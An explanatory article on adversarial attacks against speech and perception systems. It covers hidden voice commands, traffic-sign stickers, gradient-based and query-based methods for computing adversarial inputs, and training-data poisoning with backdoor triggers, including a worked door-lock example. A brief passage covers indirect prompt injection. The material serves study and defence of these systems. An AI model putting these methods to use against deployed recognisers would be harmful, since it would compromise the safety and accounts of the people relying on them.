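# Hidden manipulation of speech and perception systems: attacks on deployed models

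## Speech and perception systems, and where they can be manipulated

Hidden manipulation of speech and perception systems means altering what reaches a machine's microphone, camera or other sensor so that the software registers something the people present do not notice. The targets are everyday products such as voice assistants in phones and loudspeakers, voice and face checks that control access to accounts and buildings, and driver-assistance systems that recognise road signs. Much of what is known about these attacks comes from researchers who staged them, and an attack that works against a single model in a laboratory may not make a product do the wrong thing.

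Five kinds of model come up repeatedly. A wake-word detector runs all the time and reacts to one phrase, such as "Hey Siri". Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns speech into text. Speaker verification checks whether a voice belongs to an enrolled person, who has already given the system samples of their speech. (Speaker identification picks the most likely speaker out of several.) An object detector finds things in an image and returns a box, a label and a confidence score for each. Face recognition turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to the ones on file.

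### Five stages from sensor to action

When someone says "Hey Siri, send a message" or a car drives towards a stop sign, the sound or image passes through a sensor, preprocessing, a model and decision logic before the system acts. *Sok* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides voice systems into four layers instead, but in the same order.

In a microphone, sound moves a thin plate, the movement changes an electrical signal, and a converter samples that signal as numbers. In a camera, a lens focuses the scene onto a grid of light-sensitive cells, and the camera records the brightness at each cell as a number. An attacker who cannot touch the device can still change what it picks up by adding sound to the room, sticking something on a sign or shining light at the sign. Sensors also respond to inputs their designers never intended. Xu and colleagues include lasers among these inputs, which can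 inject commands into a microphone without anybody speaking.

Preprocessing changes the voice much more than the sign. Software selects the stretches that contain speech, filters out frequencies outside the speech band (300 to 3,400 Hz in Xu and colleagues' description) and cuts the rest into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds. For each frame it computes a short list of numbers called features. The usual method imitates the ear by spacing frequencies along the mel scale, m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700), with f in hertz. On that scale the step from 100 to 200 Hz is about 133 units and the step from 5,000 to 5,100 Hz only about 20, so fine differences between high frequencies mostly disappear.

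An attacker can exploit that loss of information, because two recordings that sound quite different to a person can produce nearly the same features. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *SoK* that image classifiers almost always take raw pixels, whereas speech systems often rely on features that engineers designed by hand. Attacks on feature extraction depend less on the particular model that follows it. For the stop sign, preprocessing may involve little more than correcting the exposure and resizing the picture.

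For each frame, the speech model then outputs a probability for every character or speech sound. In an example from Abdullah and colleagues, the raw output for the word "lock" is "llo-ockk", and a decoder searches for the most likely real words behind the string. The object detector returns a box labelled "stop sign" and a score. An attacker at this stage chooses an input that shifts the probabilities towards another answer. Someone with access to the training data could instead plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that a chosen trigger later sets off.

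Decision logic is the ordinary code that turns scores into decisions, such as whether the wake-word score clears a threshold, whether the voice matches, and which app the request concerns. Attackers can rarely change this code, but they can exploit its rules. For example, Xu and colleagues mention malicious third-party services that an assistant may open by mistake. The rules can also work against the attacker. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports the first large-scale tests of commercial sign recognition, in which many of the products kept a detected sign in memory until the car had passed it. To hide a sign from these products, an attack has to succeed whenever a detection could enter that memory.

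Suppose a sticker hides the sign at 90% of the moments when the system could detect it. If there are twenty such moments and each is independent, the sign stays hidden for the whole approach only about 12% of the time. Successive camera frames resemble one another, so assuming independence probably underestimates the attacker's success. Making the system detect a sign that isn't there is presumably easier, since a brief false detection may be enough for the system to store the sign in memory.

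Finally, the system acts. The phone sends the message, or the car shows a warning or brakes. An attacker can still alter the feedback that would reveal the attack. Assistants often answer aloud, and Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues noted in *Cocaine Noodles* (2015) that noise could drown out the reply.

### How a voice assistant chains its models

Apple's article on the iOS 17 voice trigger describes the chain from microphone to speech recognition. A small detector on a low-power processor continuously analyzes the microphone's stream. Its network sorts each frame into 23 states: three for each of seven speech sounds in the trigger phrases, one for silence and one for background. The device discards audio without the phrase. When the detector fires, a larger model scores the same snippet again. On personal devices such as the iPhone, a speaker check also compares the voice with a profile built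 from five sentences the owner spoke during set-up. Full speech recognition follows, and the speaker check can run again on the whole request, which gives it more audio to compare. In the older article *Hey Siri*, the main speech recognition and language interpretation ran on Apple's servers, but recent hardware can do the recognition on the device.

The speaker check accepts a voice if its similarity score passes a threshold, and no threshold prevents both accepting impostors and rejecting owners. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains that a stricter threshold rejects more impostors but also more owners who have a cold or are in a noisy kitchen.

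Wake-word detectors can be triggered by accident, without an attacker. Apple lists "seriously" and "cereal" among the sound-alikes, and Li and colleagues report Siri activating at "Are you serious?". To catch such accidents, Apple runs further filters over the full request. One looks for signs that the recogniser had many competing transcriptions, as it tends to with noise. Another uses only the acoustics, and a third judges from the text whether the words were meant for an assistant. A deliberate but garbled command might well be caught by the first two. A clean recording of "send a message" looks exactly like a request to an assistant, so only the speaker check could stop it. Newer assistants may replace part of this chain with an audio-language model, which takes sound as input directly and answers in text or speech.

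### Adversarial examples, perturbations and signal-to-noise ratio

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong or attacker-chosen output. The alteration is called the perturbation. If x is the original recording or image and δ is the perturbation, the model receives x + δ. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" and framed the search for one as an optimisation problem, in which the goal is to find the smallest δ that makes the model assign x + δ to a chosen label while keeping every pixel value in its valid range.

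*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described such changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". The important term is "worst-case". Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarially perturbed handwritten digits with digits under random noise about sixteen times stronger. The classifier got none of the adversarial digits right, but it got about half of the noisy ones right, even though a person could barely read them. The effect of a perturbation therefore depends less on its size than on which pixels change and in which direction.

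Size still matters for whether people notice. For sound, the usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the original sound relative to the power of the perturbation, in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(power of original / power of perturbation)

At 20 dB the original has 100 times the perturbation's power. At 10 dB it has ten times, and at 0 dB the two are equal. A higher figure means a fainter perturbation. Some researchers compute the ratio for short segments and average the results, as in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Deep Neural Network-Based Voice Processing Systems* (2021). (That overview prints the right formula and then states that a smaller SNR means a smaller perturbation, which is backwards.)

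In *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016), SNR instead compares the attacker's command with the background noise in the room. An SNR of 15 dB there means a command at 88 dB against background noise at 73 dB. A higher value makes the command easier for phones to pick up, and presumably for bystanders too. This SNR therefore can't be meaningfully compared with the SNR of a perturbation.

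### Three meanings of "hidden"

Researchers call an attack hidden in at least three senses, and the evidence each one needs is different.

A signal is imperceptible if a person with normal hearing or sight does not notice it. Humans cannot hear sound above roughly 20,000 Hz, and masking can hide a faint sound within the audible range. A loud tone raises the level at which neighbouring frequencies become audible, both while it plays and for a short time before and after. SNR alone therefore cannot determine whether a perturbation is audible, because the same perturbation power may be inaudible under loud music but noticeable as a hiss in a pause.

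Other signals are perceptible but unintelligible. People in the room hear a burst of noise but don't recognise it as "OK Google". Experiments on these signals need to test whether listeners can make out the words. Whether they would pay attention to the noise is a separate question. Vaidya and colleagues assumed, plausibly, that people almost always ignore odd electronic noises in an office, but they did not measure this.

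Other attacks use signals that people fully perceive but mistake for something harmless, such as a song that carries a command or a sticker on a stop sign that passes for graffiti. A test of whether listeners can hear a difference would count the song as a failed attack, though it may work well in a public place such as a shopping centre.

These attacks also differ in who makes the mistake. An imperceptible perturbation makes the model misinterpret an input that people understand correctly. A garbled command contains words that the attacker really put there, and people miss them while the recogniser recovers them, which is in a sense what its designers wanted.

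### Early history

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) traced adversarial machine learning to work on spam filters from 2004, and objected to the many accounts that start with images in 2013 or 2014. In the spam filter work, a few well-chosen changes to an email got it past a linear classifier and left it readable. Biggio and Roli also pointed to even earlier cases in which fake fingerprints made of plastic-like material fooled identity checks.

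Around 2013, the method changed and extended to neural networks. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues altered an image of a handwritten "3" step by step until a classifier labelled it "7", although the result barely resembled a 7. They used the same approach against a detector of malicious PDF files, where they could only add content because removing it might break the file. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get past a linear classifier almost every time.

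Szegedy and colleagues moved to larger image networks and to changes that people could hardly see. In one set of widely varied pictures, the network labelled every altered copy an ostrich. They also reported transfer, in which an input computed to fool one model also fools another. Across six small digit classifiers, inputs computed on one caused error rates on the others ranging from 2% to 87%.

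Attacks on speech recognition followed in 2015, when Vaidya and colleagues published a paper named after a phrase that Google's recogniser often mistook for "OK Google". Their method broadly kept the acoustic features that recognisers use and discarded much of what people rely on. Two of the researchers listened to around 500 garbled candidates each, and further listeners helped weed out the intelligible ones. Every command they finally selected worked on a Samsung phone running Google Now, played from loudspeakers about 30 cm away in a quiet room. The typical listener's transcription of the garbled "OK Google" contained as many errors as the phrase has speech sounds.

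Carlini and colleagues repeated the approach a year later against a newer version of Google's recogniser, with background noise, and compared people with phones. Each figure for phones below comes from 40 trials, and each figure for people from 260 to 456 transcriptions.

| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, garbled | People, normal | People, garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
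| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The attack clearly succeeded only in the first row. It failed in the last, and the researchers said they had wrongly judged that clip to be unintelligible. They also suspected that Americans find "call 911" easy to guess.

The researchers did far better when they had full knowledge of the recogniser's internals. The open-source program CMU Sphinx recognised one command made this way in 82 of 100 playbacks, while only one of 377 transcriptions by people matched the meaning of the commands they heard. But Sphinx was not a phone assistant, and the loudspeaker stood half a metre from the microphone in a room with almost no noise. No experiment in the paper produced a command that was almost totally unintelligible to people and also worked on a commercial phone. Vaidya and colleagues also assumed that the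 assistant did not check who was speaking, which was true of most devices at the time.

Lepori and Firestone (2020) argued that much of what people perceive is latent or hard to report, so comparisons between people and machines can misjudge how far their perception overlaps. Someone who cannot write down a garbled command may still have recognized it as speech or understood part of it. In the Sphinx study, when Carlini and colleagues placed a garbled phrase between two ordinary spoken ones, 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it.

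## What the attacker is assumed to know, reach and want

Carlini and colleagues did far better against CMU Sphinx than against phones, partly because they could read Sphinx's parameters. A success rate therefore means little unless we know what the attacker had to work with. Researchers state these assumptions in a threat model. For speech and perception systems, it specifies five things: what the attacker knows about the model, where they can access the signal, what output they want, who must not notice, and what the victim has to do for the attack to work.

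The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a standard vocabulary for much of this. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It has no separate headings for stealth or the victim's role, which both matter a good deal when the target is a smart speaker in a kitchen. The first edition appeared in January 2024, and the second, from March 2025, is still current. According to SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, the part on generative AI changed most in the second edition.

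### Knowledge of the model

A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and, under Vassilev and colleagues' definition, its training data. The attacker can use the parameters to calculate how each small change to the input would change the output. Anyone who downloads an open speech recogniser has most of this information. Makers of commercial assistants usually keep their models private, so Xu and colleagues treat those systems as black boxes. They still assume the attacker knows the device's brand and model and may own the same device, which would allow weeks of practice at home.

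In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows only part of the system. They might know the architecture but not the parameters, or know how the system computes its features. Speech features are widely known, since the mel scale is standard textbook material.

Black-box attackers also differ in what they get back from the system. If it returns a confidence score, they can see that a change moved the score from 0.71 to 0.74 and keep going in that direction. If it returns only "accept" or "reject", they learn something only when a change flips the decision, and most changes don't. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. An online service might answer that many in minutes, but a bank's telephone line would probably block the caller after a few failures.

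A transcript gives an attacker more information than a yes or no but less than a score. *Decoding Deception* (Aravindhan, Govindarajulu and Shah, 2025) attacked Whisper, an openly released speech recogniser, using only its transcripts. The attack converted the correct transcript and the new one into lists of numbers and used the similarity between the lists as a graded signal to follow. About half the words came out wrong, but the SNR was only 1.5 to 4 dB, so the perturbation had roughly 40% to 70% of the power of the speech. An attack with full access to another open recogniser, Wav2Vec, raised the share of wrong words from about 3% to 45% at 22 dB, where the perturbation has less than 1% of the power of the speech. The models and methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but the attack without inside knowledge needed far more noise.

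### Access to the signal

An attacker who can submit a file to the system controls every sample of the recording. Some experiments assume even more access. The white-box attack on Whisper by Aravindhan and colleagues altered the features computed from the recording, which an attacker playing audio through a loudspeaker cannot do directly.

Sound played over the air weakens with distance and picks up echoes and room noise. Xu and colleagues therefore judge attacks by their maximum working distance as well as their success rate. An attacker using a telephone line does not have to play the sound through a loudspeaker into a room, but the line traditionally carries only a narrow band of frequencies, so any part of the perturbation outside that band is lost.

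A physical object such as a sticker has to work at many distances and angles, in changing light, and through whatever camera the car has. Once in place it can't adapt, but it needs no further effort and affects every car that passes. An attacker with access to training data acts before the product exists. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add control over resources, meaning documents or web pages that the model will later process. A recording that someone asks an assistant to summarise is such a resource too.

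Researchers usually rule out some kinds of access. Xu and colleagues assume that the device is trustworthy and its communications are encrypted, which excludes an attacker who has already broken into the phone. Such an attacker could send a message from it without an adversarial example.

### Aim, stealth and the victim's part

In a targeted attack the attacker wants a particular output, while in an untargeted attack any error will do. Targeted attacks are harder, and the difference is easy to underestimate. In one untargeted example from Aravindhan and colleagues, "the beak of it" became "the peak of it", a harmless change. In a targeted one, "Okay Google, open Youtube" became "Okay Google, uninstall Youtube" at an SNR of 22 dB. Turning "A cold, lucid indifference reigned in his soul" into "Google cancel my schedule" took a stronger perturbation, at 15 dB, presumably because the two sentences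 have little in common.

Such hand-picked examples are a poor guide to how often an attack works. Across the whole test set, a simpler untargeted method at about 25 dB raised the same model's word error rate only from 2.1% to 3.8%.

Whether an untargeted attack is useful depends on the product. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign doesn't care what the detector reports instead. Much the same is true of someone who wants a face check not to recognise them, but getting into another person's account requires a match with that person. Vassilev and colleagues class wrong outputs of this kind as integrity violations. They keep separate categories for attacks on availability (which would include noise that stops an assistant from hearing its owner), attacks on privacy, and attempts to get past the restrictions on a generative model.

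The three senses of "hidden" describe the signal, but a threat model also has to cover who might notice it. If a house is empty, an attacker can play commands through the letterbox in a clear voice. A sticker on a sign only has to look ordinary enough that nobody reports it for a few days. The hardest case is probably hiding a signal in a recording that people will listen to attentively, such as a popular song.

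The victim's part ranges from leaving a phone within earshot to unknowingly setting off the attack. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model processes for its user, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that the user is often the one harmed. The user sets off the attack with an ordinary request, such as asking for a summary. The attacker needs no equipment near the victim, but has to wait for the request and can't easily tell whether it has come.

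### Five cases compared

The table gives typical assumptions, and individual experiments depart from them.

| Case | Knowledge | Access | Aim | Who must not notice | Victim's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered sound file | Often white-box | Every sample of the file | A chosen transcript, or any error | Anyone who plays the file | None, if the attacker submits it |
| Over-the-air sound | White-box, or black-box with the same device to practise on | A loudspeaker within range | A chosen command | People in the room, if any | Leaves the device listening |
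| Sign sticker | White-box, or a surrogate model | The surface of the sign | A missed sign, or a chosen wrong one | Drivers and road crews | Drives past and relies on the system |
| Third-party audio given to an assistant | Varies; spoken instructions may need none | A recording the assistant will process | A chosen answer or action | The user, who may never listen to it | Asks the assistant to process it |
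| Poisoned training data | From almost none to full | Some training examples, perhaps without their labels | A chosen output on a trigger, or general damage | Whoever collects the data and tests the model | The developer trains on it |

The altered file gives the attacker the most control and the experimenter the cleanest measurements, so it is a natural place for research to start. Success with it doesn't carry over to the second row, because the room changes the sound. With a third-party recording, the assistant may well receive the file itself, with no loudspeaker or microphone in between, so the attacker regains much of the precision lost when sound travels through the air.

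### Poisoning and backdoors

The first four cases change only the model's input, whereas poisoning changes the model itself through its training examples. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first known poisoning attack was in 2006 and targeted software that learned to recognise computer worms.

The crudest poisoning attack makes the model worse at everything. Developers usually catch this because accuracy drops on the standard tests. Targeted poisoning changes the answer for only a few chosen inputs. A backdoor ties the wrong answer to a trigger, which the attacker can later add to almost any input.

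Suppose a company is training the recogniser for a voice-controlled door lock on thousands of short recordings, each labelled with the word spoken. An attacker wants a faint chirp to trigger the output "unlock". They add the chirp to some recordings of other words, label them all "unlock", and get them into a public collection that the company uses. Training adjusts the network to predict the labels, and every recording with the chirp is labelled "unlock", so the network learns to output "unlock" for the chirp as well as for the spoken word.

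The company then tests the recogniser on recordings that don't contain the chirp, and the results look normal. Months later the attacker plays the chirp while somebody near the door is talking, and the recogniser outputs "unlock".

BadNets worked this way in 2017, using a small patch added to images. Vassilev and colleagues call it the first backdoor poisoning attack, and say backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later input. Attacking the door lock this way would be hard for a burglar, who would have to get recordings into a dataset and later bring a loudspeaker to the door.

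Labels are another obstacle. If volunteers send in recordings and someone else transcribes them, the transcriber will write down the word that was spoken, and the false "unlock" labels never enter the training data. The attacker then has to plant the trigger in recordings whose labels are correct. Such clean-label backdoors are possible, but Vassilev and colleagues note that they typically need more poisoned examples. For speech, it seems more realistic to assume that the attacker can't control the labels.

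Triggers have become harder to spot. Vassilev and colleagues describe work by Shi and colleagues, who inserted an unnoticeable sound into live speech. They optimised the sound and the target model together during training, which seems to require control over the training. Wenger and colleagues backdoored face recognition using ordinary objects, including sunglasses and earrings, as triggers. *Backdoor Attacks against Voice Recognition Systems* (2024) reviews research that includes triggers based on ultrasound, raised pitch and converted voices. A listener checking the training recordings would not hear the ultrasound and might not find the raised pitch or converted voices suspicious.

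Aravindhan and colleagues report that poisoned data raised Whisper's word error rate from under 6% to 67%, but this figure can't be taken as the effect of corrupting a training set. They describe adding perturbations to the input, the same method they used in their attacks on finished models.

Publishers of very large training datasets may distribute a list of web addresses and leave each developer to download the contents. Vassilev and colleagues explain that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace what they serve. They conclude that someone with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used for training. Publishers can counter this by listing a cryptographic hash for every file, so that developers can detect and discard files that have changed. The hash doesn't help if the file was already bad when the publisher first recorded it. Controlling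 a fraction of a dataset also isn't enough for a working backdoor, because the trigger still has to survive training and the attacker still has to reach the product.

A developer can also acquire a backdoor by building on someone else's model. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which backdoors in pre-trained models persisted after further training. Voice enrolment uses far less data, and a profile may rest on five sentences, so a single bad one makes up a fifth of the data. The real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues list involved chatbots, spam filters and malware scanners that kept learning from users after release. A recogniser trained only before release gives attackers fewer such opportunities.

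### The case against small-perturbation threat models

Much of the research on adversarial examples assumes the same threat model. The attacker receives a normal input x, knows the model completely, and may submit x + δ if the size of δ stays below a small limit ε. This makes results easy to measure and compare, but probably few real attackers are in that position.

The limit on perturbation size is the strangest assumption, because it makes sense only if somebody else has chosen the original input x and will check that it still looks or sounds the same. An attacker who shouts commands to a voice assistant through the letterbox of an empty house has no original recording to preserve. Someone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bin bag, which hides it from people as well as cars. In one case that Vassilev and colleagues recount, people trying to get past a commercial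 detector of fraudulent web pages cropped, masked or blurred their images without using optimisation. Small perturbations do suit a song with a hidden command, or a recording that a user will hear before giving it to an assistant. Such attacks are possible, but they are a small part of what an attacker could try.

Worst-case tests are usually defended on the grounds that they measure the model itself, regardless of who is attacking it today. Vassilev and colleagues give this as the main reason for studying white-box attacks, though they concede that the assumptions are very strong. If a perturbation with under 1% of the power of the speech can ruin a transcript, the recogniser is relying on something other than what people hear, even if nobody ever exploits it. It is also risky to rely on attackers not knowing the model, since models leak and attackers can learn a good deal about them by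 sending queries. Researchers have repeatedly published defences that held against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones, and Tramèr and colleagues alone bypassed 13 of them.

This reply makes a convincing case for assuming that the attacker knows everything about the model, since a defence that holds against such an attacker should also hold against one who knows less and is otherwise bound by the same rules. It does much less to justify the limit on perturbation size, because the person with the bin bag isn't bound by it. A detector could withstand every perturbation smaller than ε and still miss a sign with a sticker over a quarter of its surface.

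## How an adversarial input is computed

The limit ε may describe few real attackers, but it turns the search for a perturbation into a well-defined mathematical problem. Take a recording x, a speech recogniser f and a transcript y that the attacker wants. The loss L measures how far the recogniser's output is from y, and it falls as the recogniser gives y a higher probability. The attacker looks for the perturbation that brings the loss as low as possible within the limit. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, state the problem in roughly this form:

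minimise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ measures the perturbation's size, often as the largest change to any single sample or pixel. In that case, ε = 0.001 lets each sample or pixel change by up to 0.001. In an untargeted attack, y is the correct answer instead, and the attacker maximizes the loss.

Computing an adversarial input is nearly the same problem as training a model. During training, developers keep the recordings fixed and use the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each parameter, to adjust the parameters. An attacker who has the parameters keeps them fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input instead. One forward and backward pass through the network gives the slope of the loss for every sample in the recording.

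### Many small changes in the same direction

Suppose a model computes its score as a weighted sum of the samples in one second of sound, which is 16,000 numbers at a common sampling rate. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker raises each sample with a positive weight and lowers the others, all by 0.001. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 to the score, and together they add 0.16.

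If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the changes would cancel out. The total would typically be about √16,000, or 126, times a single contribution, which comes to about 0.0013. Both perturbations have the same power and therefore the same SNR, but the random one moves the score only about 1/126 as far. Whether a shift of 0.16 changes the decision depends on how close the score was to the threshold.

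Goodfellow and colleagues gave a general rule that, with n inputs and weights of average size m, the worst perturbation moves the score by ε·m·n. The effect of random noise grows only with √n, so the attacker's advantage over noise increases with the length of the recording. For ten seconds of sound, it would be a factor of 400. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' comparison with random noise.

### Gradient steps and penalties

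A neural network isn't a weighted sum, but over a small enough range it behaves roughly like one, with the gradient in place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step on that basis:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss for the correct answer, and "sign" keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. Every sample moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the desired answer and subtracts the step. Software then clips any value outside the valid range, such as 0 to 255 for a pixel, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains.

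For a simple classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, this one step is the worst possible perturbation of its size. It raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network that classified all ten digits got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The perturbation in both tests was large, a quarter of the range from black to white, but people can still read such digits.

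One big step overshoots where the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

Π is the projection, which moves any input outside the permitted range to the nearest point inside it. Suppose ε is 0.001, α is 0.00025 and a sample starts at 0.2000. Four upward steps bring it to 0.2010. A fifth would take it to 0.20125, so the projection returns it to 0.2010. If the gradient later changes sign, the sample can move down again. Without the projection, fifty steps could move the sample more than twelve times the allowed distance. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, ran fifty steps from each of five starting points, since a single search can get stuck. The paper usually cited for the method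 is *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which proposed training networks on the worst inputs that such a search finds.

Both methods fix the size of the perturbation in advance. The form associated with Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner makes size part of what the attacker minimises. In the notation of Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*, it is:

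minimise D(x′, x) + c · J(x′, y)

D is the distance between the altered and original recordings, J measures how far the output is from the target, and c sets the balance between them. If c is too small, the transcript doesn't change, and if it is too large, the perturbation is louder than necessary. The attacker tries several values and keeps the faintest perturbation that works. This takes longer than a single gradient step, but the result is more useful because it shows how little the attacker needs to change. For speech, J also has to allow for the timing of the words.

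### Making the input survive a room or a road

A perturbation computed for a file may depend on the exact position of every sample. Suppose the signs of the weights in the linear example vary at random from one sample to the next. Sound travels about 2 cm in a sixteen-thousandth of a second, so moving the loudspeaker back by 2 cm delays the sound by one sample. Each change is then multiplied by the next sample's weight, the signs match only by chance, and the effect falls from 0.16 to about 0.0013. Real recognisers depend much less on exact timing, but echoes and microphones distort a perturbation in other ways.

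Expectation over transformation deals with this by minimising the average loss over many versions of the input that the sensor might receive:

minimise E[ L(f(t(x + δ)), y) ] subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

E stands for the average over t, a randomly chosen transformation such as a room's echo, a distance, a camera angle or a change of lighting. At each step, the attacker's program simulates several transformations, averages the gradients and adjusts the input accordingly.

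Averaging over loudspeaker positions reduces the gain from a perturbation of a given size. In the linear example, a perturbation that has to work at two positions can exploit only the samples whose two weights agree in sign, about half of them, so the score rises by 0.08 at either position instead of 0.16. For sixteen positions, the best average gain is about 0.03, and getting back to 0.16 would take a perturbation five times as large, which is 14 dB louder. This may partly explain why adversarial sounds meant to be played through the air tend to be easier to hear than those meant to be supplied as a file.

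AdvPulse, an attack that Wang and colleagues describe, applies the idea to timing by optimising a short sound over random time shifts and many recordings, so that it would work without careful synchronisation with the victim's speech. Other attackers simulate echoes with room impulse responses, which record how a room reflects a short, sharp sound. Zheng and colleagues cite one such attack that succeeded about 60% of the time over the air. For objects in front of a camera, *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) adds the limits of printing to the changes in light and angle. But a simulation covers only the conditions the attacker thought to include, and Wang and colleagues found that over-the-air results remain unreliable from one environment to another.

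### Without the parameters: surrogate models

An attacker who lacks the model's parameters can't compute its gradient. One workaround is to compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the target. The surrogate can be an openly released recogniser, or a smaller model trained to reproduce the target's answers to recordings the attacker sends it.

Wang and colleagues say that a home-made surrogate is inaccurate because commercial recognisers are far larger, and that it may match the target well only on the recordings used to train it. Zheng and colleagues say that adversarial audio transfers poorly even between ready-made recognisers.

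Their own attack without queries, NI-Occam, compensates by blending acoustic traces of the spoken command into music. In 2021 they played the results about 15 cm from five commercial assistants, and 52% worked within three attempts, at an average SNR of 9.65 dB. The computation clearly helped, since mixing the spoken command directly into the music worked only 20% of the time, even at 7 dB, where the command was more prominent. Still, this is weak evidence that small perturbations transfer, because the input contained much of what makes the command recognisable as speech. Two years later, Wang and colleagues tested several kinds of attack on newer products and concluded that white-box attacks were ineffective when the attacker had no access to the model.

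### Without the parameters: queries

The other black-box route is to query the target itself. If it returns a score, the attacker can change one sample by a tiny amount h, see how much the score changes and divide by h to estimate the slope. Doing this for every sample in one second of sound takes 16,000 queries before the attacker can take a single step. Practical methods shift many samples at once in random directions, or combine the best of earlier attempts. They can still need many queries. Zheng and colleagues report that one of these attacks, by Taori and colleagues, used about 300,000 queries against the open recogniser DeepSpeech and succeeded 35% of the time.

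When a system returns only accept or reject, the estimated slope is nearly always zero, because few small changes to the input flip the decision. The same happens when the attacker can only mark a transcript as right or wrong. Zheng and colleagues wrote the resulting problem as minimising a score that equals the input's distance from the original recording if the output is the desired one, and infinity otherwise.

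Their attack, OCCAM, avoids this problem by starting with an input that already works. For speech recognition, this is a recording of a synthetic voice speaking the command, which the service transcribes correctly. OCCAM uses a binary search to blend that recording with the harmless original until the service only just recognises the command. It then divides the audio samples into groups and tries random changes to one group at a time, biased towards the original. It keeps a change if the service still returns the command and the sound is closer to the original. It also uses successful changes to guide the direction of later ones.

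Zheng and colleagues gave OCCAM a fixed 30,000 queries per input, or 10,000 on Google's service, and used them to make an already successful input fainter. Wang and colleagues report that OCCAM requires up to 30,000 queries to compromise a commercial service, which is easy to misread as the number needed for a first success. Because OCCAM started from successful inputs, its 100% success rate, ten commands out of ten on each of five services, was almost guaranteed. Five competing methods that also used only the final output had the same success rate, but their SNR averaged between 6 and 9 dB, compared with 14.4 dB for OCCAM. At 14.4 dB, the perturbation has a little under 4% of the power of the original. All of these inputs were files sent directly to the services.

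The query budget is far above the 1,000 queries that Vassilev and colleagues give as typical for fooling a classifier. An exact transcript is presumably harder to obtain than a wrong label, and a typical recording has nearly 100,000 samples.

Sending 30,000 queries takes more than eight hours at one query per second, and 300 days under a limit of 100 a day, unless the attacker can spread them over many accounts. Assistants are harder to query. Siri has no programming interface, so the attacker has to play each attempt aloud, and background noise may change the response to the same sound. Zheng and colleagues argue that providers can easily hide confidence scores because ordinary users hardly need them. OCCAM's results suggest that hiding the scores makes an attack slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

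### Why such inputs exist and transfer

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linearity. Designers build networks to behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train, but in a nearly linear model with many inputs, small changes to each input can add up to a large change in the output. Two results support this explanation. A single gradient step, though crude, succeeded in producing adversarial examples. A network's scores also changed in almost straight lines as the perturbation grew, and its answers were wrong over wide ranges rather than in isolated spots.

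"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" proposes that adversarial inputs transfer between networks because networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. The test used altered digits computed on a deep network. When a simple, largely linear classifier also got a digit wrong, it chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to particular points, the figure was 54.3%. The linear classifier's higher agreement fits the hypothesis, but 54.3% is still well above chance for a model that is far from linear, so something besides linearity probably contributes to transfer.

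*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation's central assumption. Many networks divide the space of inputs into regions and are exactly linear inside each one. If the explanation held strictly, an original and its altered copy should lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This refutes the strict version but not a looser one. Because the single-step attack works, the slope at the original must still predict the network's behavior fairly well outside the original's region.

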